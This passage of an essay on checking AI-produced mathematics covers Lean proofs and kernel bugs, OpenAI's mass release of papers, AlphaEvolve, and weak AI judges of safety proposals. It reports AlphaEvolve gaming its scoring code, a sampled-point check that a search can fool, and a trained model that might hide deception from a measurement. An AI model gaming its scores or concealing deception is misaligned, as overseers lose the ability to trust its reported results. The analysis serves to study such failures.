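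A formal proof can also differ from the written one. OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, came with a written proof and a formal one in Lean code. A team led by Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge found that the two don't match, according to Hindustan Times. Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, so the mismatch mainly affects people trying to learn from the paper.

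The proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 shows that people may need to read very little of a result. According to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found the proof with the company's model Claude and published about 17 million lines of Lean code. Nobody can read that much, but the statement being proved fits on one line. It was already in Lean's standard library, according to Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática*, so Alpöge and Claude had no opportunity to make it easier to prove.

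Lean's kernel can have bugs too. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known open problem about sequences of whole numbers, and a bug let it pass the kernel's check. The disproof was a deliberate stunt, and reviewers could easily see the trick. Lean's developers say they released a fix an hour after receiving a report of the bug, in an account quoted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* describes a wager on whether a false proof will survive both human and AI scrutiny within a year.

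The pessimistic argument applies here in principle, because a stronger searcher is better at finding bugs in the kernel. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, confirms that AI models have become very good at finding such bugs, but has never seen an AI agent exploit one without being asked to. Developers have used the bug reports to repair the kernel and now have 36 separate checkers. A false proof has to pass every checker that people run on it, and different programs rarely share a bug. Breitner also built a checker that has been proved never to accept a false statement, and mathematicians used it on the Riemann hypothesis.

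None of these checkers measures whether a theorem is worth proving, so a search that maximised the number of checked theorems could produce many true but pointless ones. Choosing the problems in advance prevents this, but Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that several mathematicians suspect the model posed some of the 372 problems itself. Some of the questions were very specific or went against what experts believed. OpenAI didn't answer a question about this. Buzzard looked at 30 of the papers in number theory and found seven relevant, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). The release does cover 90 problems from a list of the 500 most important in mathematics, although AI models compiled that list.

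### Proofs without a formal check

More than half of OpenAI's papers had no Lean code. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the company withdrew three papers within a day because of a sign error, which broke an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 others. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI says an internal audit found the problems, while Infobae credits outside experts.

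Three of the roughly 400 papers were withdrawn, which is under 1%, but that counts only papers with an error that somebody found on the first day and couldn't repair. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but he also expects some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

Errors also spread when results depend on one another. The release includes an answer to a version of Hilbert's tenth problem, the question of whether any algorithm can decide if an equation has a solution in fractions. Leech and colleagues note that the proof relies on two other new results from the same release. If each unchecked proof had an independent 5% chance of a fatal error, a result that needs three of them to be right would have about a 14% chance of failing.

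The only practical alternative to a formal check is often review by a small group of experts. OpenAI says its model has also proved that Yang–Mills theory, which describes how elementary particles interact, is mathematically well defined, but it hasn't released the 1,147-page proof. Hindustan Times reports that a committee of five physicists wants to be convinced the proof is correct before OpenAI releases it. With the Riemann hypothesis, by contrast, the non-profit that develops Lean confirmed a far longer proof the day after Alpöge announced it.

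### Numerical scores

Many mathematical problems involve finding an object that is as large, small or evenly spaced as possible, and a program can score each attempt. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve searches for such objects by having language models rewrite the programs that construct them and keeping the versions that score best. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), Bogdan Georgiev, Javier Gómez-Serrano, Terence Tao and Adam Zsolt Wagner tried it on 67 problems. According to the summary in *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026), it rediscovered most of the best known constructions and improved several. The improvements include new bounds for the finite field Kakeya problem, which is to find how small a set can be if it contains a line in every direction.

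Georgiev and colleagues also found that AlphaEvolve exploited flaws in the scoring code. In a blog post about the project, Tao described a search for a polygon in which every corner is equally far from four others. Computers store distances with rounding errors, so the scoring code treated distances as equal if they matched to high precision. AlphaEvolve placed many of the corners at almost the same point, which made the differences between their distances too small to detect.

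Another flaw arises when code tests a condition at only some of the points where it should hold. Suppose a function must never fall below zero between 0 and 1, and the code tests it at 0, 0.001, 0.002 and so on. The function −A × sin²(1000πx) is zero at every tested point but falls to −A between them. It passes for any A, so a search that gains score by making A larger can violate the condition by any amount.

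The fix is to make the scoring code strict enough to reject every invalid function, even though it then rejects some valid ones too. If the slope of the function never exceeds 10, the function can't fall more than 0.005 between neighbouring test points, so requiring a value of at least 0.005 at each point guarantees that the condition holds. The team took this approach by basing scores on the worst case wherever a measurement was uncertain. They also replaced ordinary computer arithmetic with exact arithmetic, or with interval arithmetic, which calculates a range that must contain the true number.

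These exploits are much less of a problem than the ones in reward models. A mathematician who sees the corners piled on top of one another knows immediately that something is wrong and can write a stricter test. Setting up a problem usually took no more than a few hours, so trying again is quick. A flawed scoring program can therefore still guide a useful search if somebody can check the top-scoring results exactly afterwards.

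### Safety research judged by opinion

Thomas and Kwa applied their model of value plus error to plans for aligning AI, or making AI systems pursue what people want. Suppose an AI system proposes many such plans and someone chooses the one people rate highest. If the raters' errors are independent of quality and have a sufficiently heavier tail than quality does, the chosen plan will be no better on average than a random one, and a random plan for a problem this hard would probably fail. No program can check whether such a plan would work, so the size of the raters' errors matters a lot.

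*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asks a judge to choose the better of two AI safety proposals. On 92 pairs, the best model agreed with the experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people. Random guessing would score between 40% and 60% about 95% of the time, so the best model did hardly better than chance. Picking the best of several models also inflates its score. In November 2026, Sarah Wang repeated the test with newer models. Two scored near chance, and OpenAI's flagship, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored below chance. The test is too small to show that newer models are worse judges, but the results give no sign that progress in mathematics has made them better.

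If we assume that quality and ratings both follow bell curves and that the experts' labels are correct, we can convert these percentages into gains from search. The ratings of a judge who picks the better of two random proposals with probability p then have a correlation of sin(π(p − ½)) with quality, which is 0.31 for p = 60% and 0.75 for p = 77%. The table shows how many standard deviations above average the top-rated proposal's quality is.

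| Proposals rated | 60% accuracy | 77% accuracy | Perfect judge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 0.8 | 1.9 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 1.0 | 2.4 | 3.2 |

The 60% judge choosing from 100 proposals does about as well as a perfect judge choosing from three. To match the 77% judge choosing from 100, the 60% judge would need roughly a billion proposals. Improving the judge therefore helps far more here than enlarging the search. A judge whose true accuracy was below 50% would choose worse-than-average proposals, and more search would make its choices even worse.

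Even these gains may be overestimated. They assume bell curves, which are the favourable case, and the judge's accuracy on ordinary pairs is weak evidence of its accuracy on proposals that a strong search has selected or designed to score well with it. The experts' labels could also contain mistakes that other experts share, in which case some of the judge's measured accuracy would be agreement with those mistakes.

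AI systems have done much better at safety research when they had something to measure. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues (2026) had AI agents at Anthropic look for ways to reduce ten failures, such as deception and sycophancy, in small open models. The agents reduced all ten, and their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

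This is good evidence that search can improve on human ideas even without a proof checker. However, a measured rate of deception is a proxy. A training method could lower it by making a model honest or by making it deceive in ways the measurement doesn't detect, much as a coding agent can pass the visible tests without writing a working program. Researchers had also already identified and defined these ten failures. TASTE is closer to the earlier problem of deciding which research is worth doing, where the measurements may not exist yet.

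### The missing failures

OpenAI published only the results it judged significant enough, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. A list of successes can prove that a search is able to find excellent solutions, but it can't show how often the search succeeds or how its errors grow as the search gets stronger.

The more often a model fails, the less one should trust its successes that nobody has checked formally, because false passes make up a larger share of all passes. If a model solves 350 of 4,000 problems, and for 1% of the other 3,650 it writes a wrong proof that reviewers miss, about 9% of the published proofs are wrong. A reader can't work out this share from the published proofs alone. A reliable formal check of both proof and statement would keep the number of wrong published proofs close to zero,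 however many problems the model failed to solve.

OpenAI disclosed that it had tried about 4,000 problems, which is more than companies often reveal, but it didn't say which ones the model failed to solve. Sutherland thinks it should publish those too. Leech and colleagues add that OpenAI released the prompts and summaries of the model's attempts for only ten of the results. They also point out that the model solved a much smaller share of these problems than the 45% in an earlier announcement. Without both lists of problems, readers can't tell from the two rates whether the model had become less reliable or the problems had become harder.

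When outsiders choose a fixed set of problems, a company can't leave out the difficult ones. In February 2026, OpenAI ran an internal model on all ten research problems in First Proof, a challenge set by outside mathematicians, and published its attempts (*Our First Proof submissions*, 2026). But ten problems are too few to estimate a low error rate, and OpenAI says that correctness was hard to establish without expert review.

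The October release could eventually provide a better estimate. OpenAI has said that it will keep adding Lean proofs, and formalising a paper that originally had none tests the informal checks it passed. If people formalised 100 of these papers, chosen at random, and five turned out to be beyond repair, the error rate would be around 5%. The choice must be random because people would otherwise start with the proofs that are easiest to formalise, which may also be the most likely to be correct. Alignment research has no equivalent way to find out later which highly rated proposals were wrong, except by trying them.
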